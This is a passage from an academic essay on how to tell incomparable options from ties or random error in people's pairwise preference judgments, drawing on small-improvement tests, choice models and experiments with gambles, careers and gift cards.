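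A larger shift on high-conflict pairs therefore suggests that the rater's weights are unsettled, but it does not establish that the rater has no ranking. Someone might hold a definite weight, neglect it when the introduction draws attention elsewhere, and return to it if reminded. The two descriptions might also differ in meaning. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which makes the programme better than one in which exactly 400 will die. McDonald and colleagues note that critics dispute whether such descriptions convey the same information.

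Crossing two wordings cannot reveal an effect of the pairwise format itself, because every version of the question is a comparison. In *Moral preference reversals*, participants who rated acts separately judged that directly killing one person to save many was worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they evaluated the acts together, the difference reversed. Someone's pairwise answers could suggest a settled preference even if they would give the opposite verdict when judging each act alone.

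### Whether to exclude frame-sensitive pairs

A rater who has no ranking of two options may let the wording decide between them, so a pair on which the wording changes the answer can be evidence of incomparability. Suppose the rater with the range of weights names A ten times out of ten after the introduction about waiting and B ten times out of ten after the one about medical benefit. Their answers are perfectly stable under each wording, and the reversal between wordings is one of the clearest signs that they have no settled ranking. If the analyst discards every such pair, the remaining pairs will mostly be those that people can rank or those for which they have a fixed tie-breaker.

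The objection is correct, and it is better to keep the pairs and measure the effect of wording. The analyst can use pairs with small conflicts to estimate how much wording changes a rater's answers in general, then test whether it changes answers on high-conflict pairs more, and whether the rater still wavers when the wording stays the same. There is still good reason to exclude raters who fail dominated pairs and comparisons whose two descriptions differ in meaning.

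An analyst can keep the pairs without counting every frame-sensitive answer as incomparability. Principled incomparability has to persist when raters are attentive and motivated, and some effects of presentation do not. *Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019) studied the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A makes more people choose A. The effect disappeared when people had time and incentives to revise their choices. An experimenter could similarly show raters both introductions together and let them revise their answers. Raters who were merely distracted by the wording should then choose the same patient for both versions. A rater who still cannot choose may be unable to rank the patients, or may be indifferent between them, since an indifferent rater would be just as easy to sway and would have no more reason to settle on either one.

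## Small improvements and higher stakes as tests for indifference

If a rater wavers between two patients out of indifference, a slightly stronger claim for one of them should end the wavering, but it may not if the rater cannot rank them. Joseph Raz made this point with the example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but Raz thought this conclusion was wrong. Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form.

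1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

The conclusion depends on the rule that if A+ ≻ A and A ~ B, then A+ ≻ B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies this as the exact form of transitivity needed and describes two related tests. If A and B are equal, a slightly worse version of A should lose to B, and a variant exactly as good as A should still tie with B.

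Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument also works in reverse. Someone who assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal can treat the same three premises as proof that transitivity fails. A rater who accepts all three premises therefore has either an incomplete ranking or an intransitive one, and deciding which requires a further reason.

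### A direct test with careers and leisure

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the argument on people recruited online. One group of 99 compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and another group of 97 compared careers at two law firms. Participants could answer that the first career was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The experimenters then added two extra holidays to the first career and asked again. Finally, they asked whether that career was better with the extra holidays than without them.

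| Participants who gave these answers | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Neither" at first | 42 | 92 |
| Still "neither" after the extra holidays | 33 (79%) | 9 (10%) |
| Also called the career better with the holidays than without | 20 (48%) | 1 (1%) |

Two extra holidays settled the choice between the law firms for most people, as they should if the firms were equally good, but not the choice between law and art. A second study asked people to compare going out with friends and doing sports, then improved one option by one dollar. Sixty percent of those who had first answered "neither" gave the same answer again. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77 percent switched to the improved club.

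The 20 people in the last row matter most for the argument because only they accepted all three premises. The other 13 who stayed with "neither" did not think extra holidays made even the legal career better, so for them the experiment included no improvement. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some of these people were inattentive, wanted to be consistent, or found two holidays too small a benefit to matter.

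### Vagueness, ignorance and unnoticed improvements

According to Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the musical one, even though one of the three holds.

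In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but gives two reasons to reject that explanation. First, people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulating where baldness begins, but stipulating that the legal career is better leaves open whether it really is. Second, vagueness would forbid a series of choices that ends with something worse than the chooser could have had, such as swapping A+ for B and later B for A, while Chang thinks hard cases permit this.

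The first reason is not decisive. Little depends on whether a man counts as bald, and a stipulation might feel just as empty if the vague matter were important. The dispute is mostly about the value of the options, so it matters less when analyzing judgments. If it is indeterminate for a rater which patient has the stronger claim, the rater neither ranks one above the other nor considers them equal, whatever the source of the indeterminacy.

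A rater's ignorance is a bigger problem for the analyst. The rater might have a definite exchange rate between waiting time and life-years without knowing what it is. If the rate is 5 but the rater knows only that it lies between 2 and 8, one more year of life puts Patient A ahead without the rater being able to tell.

Messerli and Reuter reply that people know well what an evening with friends or a session of sport is like, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain the results of their second study. They also doubt that people were merely unsure which of two close options they preferred, since the added dollar should then have helped them decide. This second argument assumes that the uncertainty was worth less than a dollar. Someone unsure by ten dollars' worth would still be unsure after gaining one.

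A rater might also fail to notice the improvement. Asking the rater to compare A+ with A helps rule this out, but not completely, because the improvement is easier to notice when the two options are nearly identical than when they are very different.

### The small-improvement test with forced choices

L. J. Savage's version of the argument illustrates the pattern to look for in forced choices. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still hesitates between the pony and the same bicycle with a bell added. But the child immediately chooses the bicycle with the bell over the one without it.

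Suppose a rater compares A+, A and B in pairs many times, choosing A+ over A 88 percent of the time and splitting evenly between A and B. In a Bradley–Terry model, the even split means that uA = uB, so the model predicts that A+ also beats B 88 percent of the time. If the rater chooses A+ over B only 55 percent of the time, the model does not fit, and neither does Thurstone's model with the same noise for every pair.

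Thurstone's model can still fit if the noise depends on the pair. Let g be the value of the improvement. Then

g / σ(A+, A) = Φ⁻¹(0.88) = 1.175

g / σ(A+, B) = Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.126.

Dividing one equation by the other gives a noise ratio of about 9.3. The rater could be exactly indifferent between A and B, value the improvement, and still answer as observed if comparing A+ with B is about nine times as noisy as comparing A+ with A. The even split between A and B doesn't show how noisy that comparison is, since a tie gives 50 percent at any noise level. But A and A+ are almost the same, so comparing A with B should also be about nine times as noisy as comparing A+ with A.

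Correlated errors, as in the earlier example, could produce a ratio of nine. A correlation of 0.989 between the errors for A and A+ is enough if the errors for all three options are equally large and the error for B is independent of the other two.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) collects real choices with the same structure. In 1969 Tversky and Russo reported on prison inmates in Michigan who judged which of two rectangles was larger. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and a third was slightly larger than both and similar in shape to one of them. In a 2012 experiment, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student was roughly indifferent between them, then added a lottery that was better than one of them on both prize and probability. The last column applies Thurstone's formula to the choice shares.

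| Choice | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B | Noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger rectangle | 85% | 50% | 67% | 2.4 |
| Preferred lottery | 95% | 50% | 78% | 2.1 |
| The rater above | 88% | 50% | 55% | 9.3 |

Rectangles have definite areas, so the two equal ones are comparable in size, yet the inmates still partly failed the small-improvement test. An analyst should therefore expect partial failure when options are hard to compare, and only a failure well beyond that level needs another explanation.

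These tests require repeated answers from each rater. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes a snack experiment in which 84 percent of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58 percent favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and only 61 percent favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. KitKat looks like an improved M&M's, yet it does only slightly better against fruit snacks. But these shares would also arise if every person had a firm ranking and 39 percent ranked fruit snacks above KitKat. Similarly, if half of a group of patients firmly prefers A, half firmly prefers B, and improving A to A+ leads 5 percent of the group to switch from B, then 55 percent will choose A+ over B even though every patient has a firm preference.

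An analyst could estimate how much of a rater's noise comes from the difficulty of comparison. Si describes an experiment by Enke and Shubatt that asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, not which one they would take. With patients, the experimenter could supply a fixed scoring rule, such as one point per life-year and five per year of waiting, and ask which patient scores higher. If a rater's noise ratio is 3 in this task and 9 in ordinary judgments, difficulty of comparison does not account for the whole failure. However, some raters would do the arithmetic, which would make the comparison look easier than it is in an ordinary judgment.

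### A graded series of improvements

A single small improvement can show whether a choice was finely balanced, but not how large a change would settle it. To measure that, the experimenter improves A in steps until the rater reliably chooses it, then worsens A in steps until the rater reliably chooses B. The distance between these two points is the width of the unresolved region.

If the improvement in the 88–50–55 example is one year of life, and the pair-specific noise stays the same, A needs about nine extra years to beat B 88 percent of the time and must lose about nine to beat B only 12 percent of the time. The unresolved region is therefore about 19 years wide, compared with 2 years when the rater compares A with slightly better and worse versions of itself. These widths describe the rater's choices, whatever explains them.

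The shape of the curve may not reveal the explanation. The earlier rater finds any weight w from 2 to 8 life-years per year of waiting defensible and picks one at random for each answer. Patient A gains 10 years of life and has waited 5, and Patient B gains 20 and has waited 3. If A gains k extra years of life, A's lead is 2w − 10 + k. The last column of the table shows a rater who considers the patients exactly equal and makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4.8 life-years.

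| Extra years for A | Chooses A, range of weights | Chooses A, exact tie with error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 75% | 73% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 9 | 100% | 97% |

The two raters' judgments are almost the same until the improvement is large, and a few careless errors by the first rater would hide most of the remaining difference.

A second series, which varies a different feature, better separates unsettled weights from noise. Suppose the experimenter changes A's time on the waiting list by m years. For the rater with the range of weights, A's lead is (2 + m)w − 10. A is ahead at every defensible weight when m exceeds 3 and behind at every defensible weight when m is below −0.75. The unresolved region is therefore lopsided in years of waiting, although it was symmetrical in years of life, from −6 to +6. A rater with a fixed weight of 5 and errors of constant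 size would treat each year of waiting as five years of life. If this rater's region also ran from −6 to +6 in years of life, it would run from −1.2 to +1.2 in years of waiting. A lopsided region of the predicted size would therefore point to unsettled weights rather than a generally noisy comparison. It would not rule out a rater who has a definite weight at each moment but whose weight fluctuates.

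Forced choices can also hide the region completely. A rater who always chooses the patient with a dependent when the claims conflict will choose A until A has lost six years of life, then switch to B. The analyst will see a sharp boundary and conclude that the rater firmly prefers A by the equivalent of six years of life.

### Semiorders and just-noticeable differences

In 1956 R. Duncan Luce offered a different reason why small improvements might fail to settle a choice. He imagined a long row of cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one gram more than the last. A person would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. Luce represented such preferences with a threshold:

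A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B) + ε.

The threshold ε is a just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference the person can detect, and the resulting relation is called a semiorder. In a semiorder, strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be, so a ranking of this kind can be complete and still satisfy all three premises of the small-improvement argument.

For example, let ε = 1, with values of 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for A+. The rater notices that A+ is better than A, but cannot tell B from either of them. If A++ is noticeably better than A+, its value is above 2.1, which exceeds B's by more than the threshold, so the rater must prefer it to B. Whatever the values, if the rater cannot distinguish A from B, two noticeable improvements to A in a row must make it preferable to B. By contrast, the rater with the range of weights could notice each of five one-year improvements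 and still be unable to rank the result against B.

Counting noticeable steps therefore distinguishes a semiorder from incomparability only if the threshold is the same for every pair. If people need a larger difference to tell A from B than to tell A from A+, improving A by more than two noticeable steps can still fail to make it preferred to B, and the threshold account is then as flexible as pair-specific noise.

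Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, looked for such a threshold in judgments of length. Their 113 participants chose between two lines on a screen. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Participants knew that one line was always longer, and they earned more for choosing it. Each person saw each of 12 pairs five times with a forced choice, and five times with the option of letting the computer toss a coin instead.

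| Difference in pixels | Correct when forced | Chose the coin toss when available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 18% |
| 7 | 74% | 15% |
| 11 | 85% | 11% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
| 30 | 99% | 2% |

Accuracy rises gradually, with no sharp boundary between pairs that people can and cannot tell apart. Psychologists often define the just-noticeable difference as the one that people judge correctly 75 percent of the time, which would be a little over 7 pixels here. Even the 1-pixel pair may have been slightly distinguishable, because participants who chose a line when the coin toss was available were right 56 percent of the time.

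Participants also used the coin inconsistently. In 518 cases someone chose it at least once for a given pair, but they chose it all five times in only three of those cases. Duffy and Smith conclude that indifference is both thick, because it occurs at every difference in length, and random. A fixed threshold would explain the thickness but not the randomness.

The experiment helps in judging the career study, where participants answered each question only once. Participants who chose the coin on one trial with the 1-pixel pair chose it on about 32 percent of their other trials with that pair. If "neither" were an equally unstable answer about careers, far fewer than 79 percent of people would have repeated it after the extra holidays were added. The comparison is imperfect because the career questions came one after another, so participants could repeat their previous answer, whereas the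 repeated lines were hard to recognise. But only 10 percent of people who compared the two law firms repeated their answer, although they had the same chance to do so.

Participants took longer to choose the coin toss than to choose the wrong line, so the coin tosses were not careless answers. But they depended on more than the lines, since participants who were more averse to risk, or who believed that the coin favoured other people, chose it more often.

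### Raising the stakes

Choosing the coin instead of the longer line cost a participant about 17 cents on average for the 1-pixel pair and $5 for the 30-pixel pair, so the hardest pairs also mattered least. The same is true of any near-tie, and a rater may call two options equal, or answer at random, because the difference is not worth the effort. Raz distinguished choices of little significance from hard choices for this reason. The choice of a career, for example, matters a great deal even to someone who cannot rank the alternatives.

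One way to find out is to reward effort, for example by paying more or making the answer more likely to have real consequences. Another is to make both outcomes larger. The rater could allocate ten kidneys instead of one, either to ten patients like A or to ten like B. If values add up across patients, this multiplies the gap between the options by ten.

| What the rater has | More reward for effort | Ten patients on each side | One extra year for one of the ten A patients |
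| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slight preference not worth the effort | answers settle on one side | answers lean further to that side | adds to or subtracts from the lean |
| An exact tie | answers stay evenly split | answers stay evenly split | A becomes the clear choice if the rater notices |
| Incomparability | answers stay evenly split | answers stay evenly split | almost no effect |

With logistic errors of constant size, a slight preference of 0.1 gives a 52.5 percent choice share for one patient and 73 percent for ten, while an exact tie remains at 50 percent. The rater with the range of weights also splits evenly at both scales, because A's lead runs from −6 to +6 life-years with one patient on each side and from −60 to +60 with ten. Enlarging the outcomes therefore does not by itself distinguish incomparability from a tie, but adding a fixed improvement afterwards does. One extra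 year of life for A breaks an exact tie at either scale, whereas it raises A's share for this rater to 58 percent with one patient on each side but only to 51 percent with ten.

These predictions assume that errors do not grow as the outcomes get larger. If judging ten patients is ten times as noisy as judging one, a slight preference will stay at 52.5 percent and look like a tie. A small improvement to one option in a tied pair will also be hard to detect, as it would be if the options were incomparable.

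Rewards can also fail to settle a choice that has a definite answer. Duffy and Smith report that higher pay in another of their line experiments made people try harder but did not make them more accurate. An even split that persists despite good pay therefore does not prove that the options are tied or incomparable, since the difference may be too small for the rater to detect. It is still unknown whether higher pay would change how often people choose a coin toss.

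In moral judgments, the experimenter doesn't know the right answer, so they can't pay raters for accuracy. Paying raters to repeat their earlier answers would encourage them to adopt a fixed tie-breaker. Experimenters can avoid both problems by making the choice real, for example by donating money to whichever of two causes the rater picks, but this limits the questions they can ask.

Larger outcomes can change the trade-off. Suppose a rater is exactly indifferent between A and B, values years of life in proportion to their square root, and counts every year of waiting equally. If every figure doubles, so that A gains 20 years and has waited 10 while B gains 40 and has waited 6, the rater will prefer A. A would have to lose about six of those 20 years to restore the tie. An analyst who assumed that doubling preserves the trade-off would wrongly conclude that the rater had slightly preferred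 A all along. Allocating ten kidneys raises a similar problem, because some raters will want to divide them between the groups.

Changing the probability of the outcomes is safer, because in expected-utility theory doubling every chance of winning raises the stakes without changing the trade-off. A rater who cannot rank two lotteries when the chances are low should still be unable to rank them when the chances double, but one who found the difference too small to bother with may begin to choose consistently.

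## Letting people answer "equal" or "I cannot rank them"

If a form accepts only A or B, the analyst has to use wavering answers, or small improvements that fail to produce a clear preference, to infer whether the rater was indifferent or unable to rank the options. The alternative is to offer "equal" and "I cannot rank them" as separate answers. Messerli and Reuter's career study used a single answer, "neither better nor worse", for both indifference and incomparability. Separating the two helps only if raters can tell which one applies to them and have some reason to report it.

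### Four answers about pairs of gambles

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on Merriam-Webster's word of the day. The gamble (14, 2) paid $14 if the word three days later was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each person compared 25 gambles with (14, 2) and the same 25 with a more even gamble, (9, 11).

In the free arm, people could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, or answer "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" or "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". In the forced arm, the same people saw the same 50 comparisons with only the first two answers, and were instructed to pick whichever fitted best if they were indifferent or didn't know. The order of the arms was random.

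The results below come from the study's October 2022 revision and exclude comparisons of a gamble with itself. Nielsen (2024) still listed the study as a working paper in a curriculum vitae.

| Answer | Compared with (9, 11) | Compared with (14, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the reference gamble | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| Preferred the other gamble | 38.1% | 76.8% |
| "Exactly the same" | 4.5% | 4.5% |
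| "Don't know" | 2.1% | 3.3% |

Although "don't know" was the rarest answer, 39 percent of people gave it at least once. Those people gave it 3.3 times on average, and the highest count was 17 out of 50.

The 39 percent is less informative than it looks, because it depends on the number of questions. If everyone hit "don't know" by accident on 1 percent of questions, 38 percent of people would do so at least once in 48 questions. Those people would average only about 1.3 such answers each. Accidents could therefore account for a good share of the people who gave the answer once, but not for those who gave it many times.

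### Payment through an estimated preference

Experimenters usually pay people according to one of their choices, so they must decide what to pay someone who answers "don't know". In experiments by Cohen, Jaffray and Said in the 1980s, the experimenter chose for participants who gave that answer. A coin toss would be no better, because some people like leaving a choice to chance.

Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their answers, leaving out any "don't know" answers. They then paid the person the gamble that the estimate favoured in a comparison the person had never seen. Someone who couldn't rank two gambles therefore had a reason to say so, because a made-up answer could only make the estimate less accurate.

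They used two estimation methods with different groups. In one, they fitted a utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion and used it to predict the person's choice between (14, 2) and (9, 5). In the other, they kept a list of gambles better than the reference and a list of worse ones. If a person preferred some gamble to the reference, any gamble paying at least a dollar more in both outcomes went onto the better list. They then picked one of the lists at random for payment. If it was the worse list, the person received the reference gamble.

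Neither method gives people much incentive to answer honestly. When the chance of a verb is one in three, the first method's prediction switches from (14, 2) to (9, 5) at a risk parameter just below 1, so one answer can change the payment only for people whose estimate is close to that value. Only one person in ten received a bonus. Suppose an answer has a 2 percent chance of changing the prediction, and the wrong prediction would cost the person a dollar. The incentive is then at most a fifth of a cent. Under the second method, people gain nothing by reporting that a gamble is worse than the reference.

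Nielsen and Rigotti found statistically indistinguishable answers under the two methods and took this as a sign of robustness. We would also see this result if people ignored the payment rule. The instructions only outlined the rule, and 27 percent of people clicked to read more about it. Those who did were about 7 percentage points more likely to report "don't know".

Judging by their answers, people seem to have responded in good faith, though probably not because of the money. When one gamble paid more in both outcomes, people preferred it 89 percent of the time. Of those who never used "don't know", 91 percent explained that they had always preferred one of the gambles, and fewer than 1 percent said they distrusted the procedure.

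### Placebo pairs and missing information

Each person compared each of the two reference gambles with itself. In these placebo pairs, 93 percent answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1 percent answered "don't know". People therefore understood the "same" button, and few clicked at random, since random clicks would land on it only a quarter of the time.

However, a placebo pair is a very easy case of indifference, because people can see that the two gambles are identical without working out what either is worth. We can't infer from the result how they would answer about two different gambles that they value equally, which is the case an analyst needs to distinguish from incomparability.

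Constructing a pair that people should be unable to rank is harder. Nielsen and Rigotti tried to do this with another 200 people by replacing some of the payments with the letters x and y, which stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | Strict preference | "Exactly the same" | "Don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (14, x) with (14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| (14, x) with (8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
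| (14, x) with (14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair with long formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with long formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

Hidden amounts did not lead people to answer "don't know" when they made no difference to the ranking, as in the first two rows. When the amounts did matter, many people gave that answer, and 76 percent were willing to give it at least once in this treatment.

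But these people lacked information or faced tedious arithmetic, and neither is principled incomparability. Someone who learned x and y would immediately rank (14, x) and (14, y). The treatment shows that people use "don't know" in roughly its literal sense, which includes ignorance.

Uncertainty about the odds explains little of the use of "don't know" in the main experiment. People there had to judge for themselves how likely a verb was, and 47 percent were unsure of their estimate. Of these, 43 percent used "don't know" at least once, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new people that the chance was exactly one-third or one-half, 37 percent still used it. They conclude that imprecise tastes, here about risk, are the main source. But people who know the odds can still find it hard to work out how much they like a gamble, and the experiment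 doesn't separate that difficulty from imprecise tastes.

### Distance, response times and dominance

People answered "don't know" for gambles that were farther apart, on average, than those they called "exactly the same", which suggests that the two answers express different states of mind. Nielsen and Rigotti measured the distance between two gambles by treating each gamble's two payments as coordinates. With (9, 11) as the reference, the average distance was 4.7 for "same" answers and 6.3 for "don't know". With (14, 2), it was 6.0 and 9.2.

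A rater with a range of acceptable weights could produce this pattern. Suppose the rater judges gambles by their average payment and thinks any chance of a verb from 25 to 40 percent is reasonable. Compared with (9, 11), the gamble (8, 13) is then worth between 25 cents less and 20 cents more. The gamble (5, 19) changes both payments in the same directions, but by four times as much, so it is worth between $1 less and 80 cents more. The rater cannot rank either gamble against (9, 11), but might call (8, 13) equal to it because so little is at stake.

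Someone with a complete ranking might answer the same way if large trade-offs were harder to evaluate than small ones. The distances are therefore good evidence that people use the two answers differently, but weaker evidence that "don't know" reflects incomparability rather than difficulty.

Response times add little evidence, though they do count against the idea that people answered "don't know" to save time. Strict preferences took 8.8 seconds on average, "same" answers 9.7 and "don't know" answers 10.5. Neither of the slower averages differed significantly from the average for strict preferences (p = 0.15 and 0.08). In the forced arm, people took about as long to choose from pairs they had called "same" or "don't know" as from other pairs.

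Another check uses dominance. If a person cannot rank gamble p against the reference r, then r should not be strictly better than any gamble that pays more than p in both outcomes. Nor should a gamble that pays less than p be strictly better than r. Nielsen and Rigotti counted how many of the strict preferences about such gambles went in the right direction.

| Strict preferences in the right direction | When p was "don't know" | When p was "exactly the same" |
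| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles that dominate p, against r | 87% | 89% |
| r, against gambles that p dominates | 78% | 79% |

The figures are nearly equal because indifference leads to the same prediction. This check can show that people place both answers sensibly between the better and worse gambles, but it can't distinguish between them. The 87 percent is also weak evidence on its own, because people favoured the other gamble in 83 percent of their strict preferences when (14, 2) was the reference. Even a "don't know" given at random would therefore often pass.

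Counting only strict preferences discards the "don't know" answers, which could support a sharper test. Some of the gambles improve on others, as (7, 19) improves on (7, 16), so an analyst could count how often people who answered "don't know" about the lower-paying gamble gave the same answer about the better one. This would turn the check into a small-improvement test.

Nielsen and Rigotti note that exact indifference between different gambles should be rarer than incomparability, yet people reported it more often. Some people probably answered "exactly the same" when the gambles were close enough that the difference didn't matter to them, as Luce's threshold model would suggest.

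### Forcing a choice on the same pairs

When people had stated a strict preference in the free arm, they gave the opposite answer in the forced arm 14 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many of these reversals reveal incomparability that people hadn't noticed. On this reading, 98 percent of people have incomplete preferences, since nearly everyone either answered "don't know" or reversed at least once.

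Ordinary error would lead almost as many people to reverse a preference at least once. Each person stated about 45 strict preferences. If everyone had a complete ranking and reversed only 7 percent of the time, half the observed rate, 96 percent of people would still reverse at least once. In the true-and-error model, the observed 14 percent reversal rate corresponds to an error rate of 7.6 percent per answer. Birnbaum's students typically reversed about 10 percent of the time when they answered the same forced choice twice in a session.

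Better evidence is that, across the 24 gambles compared with each reference, the share of people who answered "don't know" was closely correlated with the share who reversed (0.83 and 0.80 for the two references). Some pairs were harder than others, but this could be because many people valued the two options about equally. Random utility also predicts more reversals on such pairs, and people may well answer "don't know" when a pair feels close. Repeating some pairs within the forced arm would have shown how much switching occurs without any change of format.

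People also contradicted themselves more when forced. In the forced arm, 4.0 percent of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of strict preferences in the free arm, or 3.3 percent when violations involving "same" answers also count. Pairs that the person had called "same" or "don't know" appeared in 29 percent of the forced violations, but also in 22 percent of the transitive comparisons. Setting aside every comparison with such a pair would therefore lower the forced rate only from 4.0 to about 3.7 percent. Most of the difference between the arms must have another source. Perhaps people think more carefully when they have four answers to consider.

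### Paying to postpone the choice

An experimenter can also let people postpone a choice for a fee, instead of asking them to state how the options compare. Someone who is indifferent and expects to stay so should not pay, because either option will do now. In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer offered people this option at a small cost in choices under risk, and concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete.

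*Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with real goods, in which one group had to choose and another could defer at a small cost. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, the goods were headsets, and 35 percent of those who could defer until the end of the experiment did so. When people in the group that could defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of the forced group. People who sometimes deferred also scored higher on a measure of indecisive personality.

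The gain in consistency can also come from leaving out the hardest choices, whether they are hard because the options are incomparable or because they are nearly equal. Suppose a rater with a complete ranking chooses the better option 95 percent of the time on half of all pairs and 60 percent of the time on the rest, which are close. If forced to choose on every pair, this rater gets 77.5 percent right. If the rater defers on all the close pairs, 95 percent of the remaining choices are right.

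Raters may also pay to postpone a choice because they want more information. Suppose a rater currently values A and B equally but expects further thought or new facts to change the difference in value, which will then be normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. Waiting and then taking the better option is worth about 0.4s more than choosing now, so a fee of 50 pence is worth paying whenever s exceeds about £1.25. This rater may have a complete ranking at every moment and expect it to change. An experimenter can weaken this motive by promising that no new information will arrive, but can't prevent raters from thinking further about the options.

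### Selecting several options

A person who may choose only one option can't show indifference through that choice. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) therefore let 273 people select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards. One group had to select at least one option from every menu. The other group could also avoid or delay the choice, at a small cost and without learning more about the cards.

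Gerasimou compared each person's selections with three models.

- In utility maximization, the person has a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and selects every option that is at least as good as all the others.
- In undominated choice, the person has an incomplete ranking and selects every option that nothing else beats.
- In dominant choice, the person has an incomplete ranking and selects an option only if it is at least as good as all the others. If no option is, the person defers.

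Someone who selects both options from a pair may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Utility maximization predicts this choice for indifference, and undominated choice also predicts it for incomparability. Choices from the other menus distinguish the two explanations. Suppose A+ is better than A. In the table, the utility maximizer is indifferent between A and B, while the undominated chooser and the dominant chooser cannot rank B against either A or A+.

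| Menu | Utility maximization | Undominated choice | Dominant choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | selects both | selects both | defers |
| A, A+ | selects A+ | selects A+ | selects A+ |
| A+, B | selects A+ | selects both | defers |
| A, A+, B | selects A+ | selects A+ and B | defers |

This is the same small-improvement test, applied to gift cards instead of careers. A+ can be any third option that beats A but not B, even if it isn't a modified version of A. A dominant chooser shows the difference more directly, by selecting both options when indifferent and deferring when unable to rank them. This distinction would be lost if people could select only one option, as in the headset experiments.

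Few people fit any model perfectly over 50 menus, so Gerasimou measured how far each person was from the nearest version of each model. Houtman and Maks's older method counts the smallest number of choices that would have to change to fit the model. Gerasimou's version gives partial credit equal to the number of options shared by the actual and predicted selections, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model predicts A and B and the person selects only A, the mismatch is one half. If the person selects only C, the mismatch is one. A model counts as explaining a person well if the total mismatch is no more than 10 percent.

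According to the summary that Gerasimou (2026) deposited with the data, the models explained about 55 percent of people well. Utility maximization best explained 33 percent, and the two incomplete-preference models best explained 22 percent. The shares were nearly the same in the 2024 revision, where almost 80 percent of the well-explained group had preferences with at least one tie between different options. Nearly two-thirds of those with incomplete preferences showed indifference in some pairs and incomparability in others.

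The 22 percent deserves some caution. Six options have 4,683 possible complete rankings with ties and 204,844 incomplete ones, so the answers of someone with a complete ranking who occasionally errs could end up closest to an incomplete one. Both counts are still tiny compared with the number of ways to answer 50 menus, so random clicking is unlikely to come within 10 percent of either kind of ranking.

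Other models without incomparability may also fit inconsistent choices. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analysed two other datasets, in which most people's choices fitted a complete strict ranking perfectly. For the other people, nearly all the behaviour was compatible with either shortlisting or limited attention. In shortlisting, a person eliminates some options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another. In limited attention, a person with a complete ranking overlooks some options. But thousands of combinations of preferences and attention could often explain one person's choices among four options. An analyst who allows for overlooked options may therefore explain nearly everyone's choices but learn little about their preferences.

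People may also select two options for reasons other than indifference or incomparability. They might want to keep their options open, but Gerasimou found no notable pattern of this in the selections. Another 10 percent of people seemed to accept anything good enough or to like letting chance decide. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) also traces deliberate randomization to indifference and hedging as well as incomplete preferences.

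### "Don't know" as an easy exit

Survey researchers worry that people answer "don't know" to save effort, and small fees do little to discourage this. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment, there was only a 1 in 75 chance of having to pay the fee for a refusal. Someone who disliked thinking about a difficult pair could therefore avoid it at an expected cost of less than a penny.

An arbitrary choice would have been just as quick, though, and the pattern of answers can help identify people who are avoiding effort, since they should answer fast and use "don't know" more as they tire. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and 26 percent answered "Don't know" at least once. These answers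 instead tended to come early in the series and went with longer response times, which Burone and Decancq take as a sign of real difficulty in evaluating the alternatives. They leave open whether the cause was unfamiliar trade-offs, preferences that people were still forming, or principled incomparability, where values cannot be weighed against each other.

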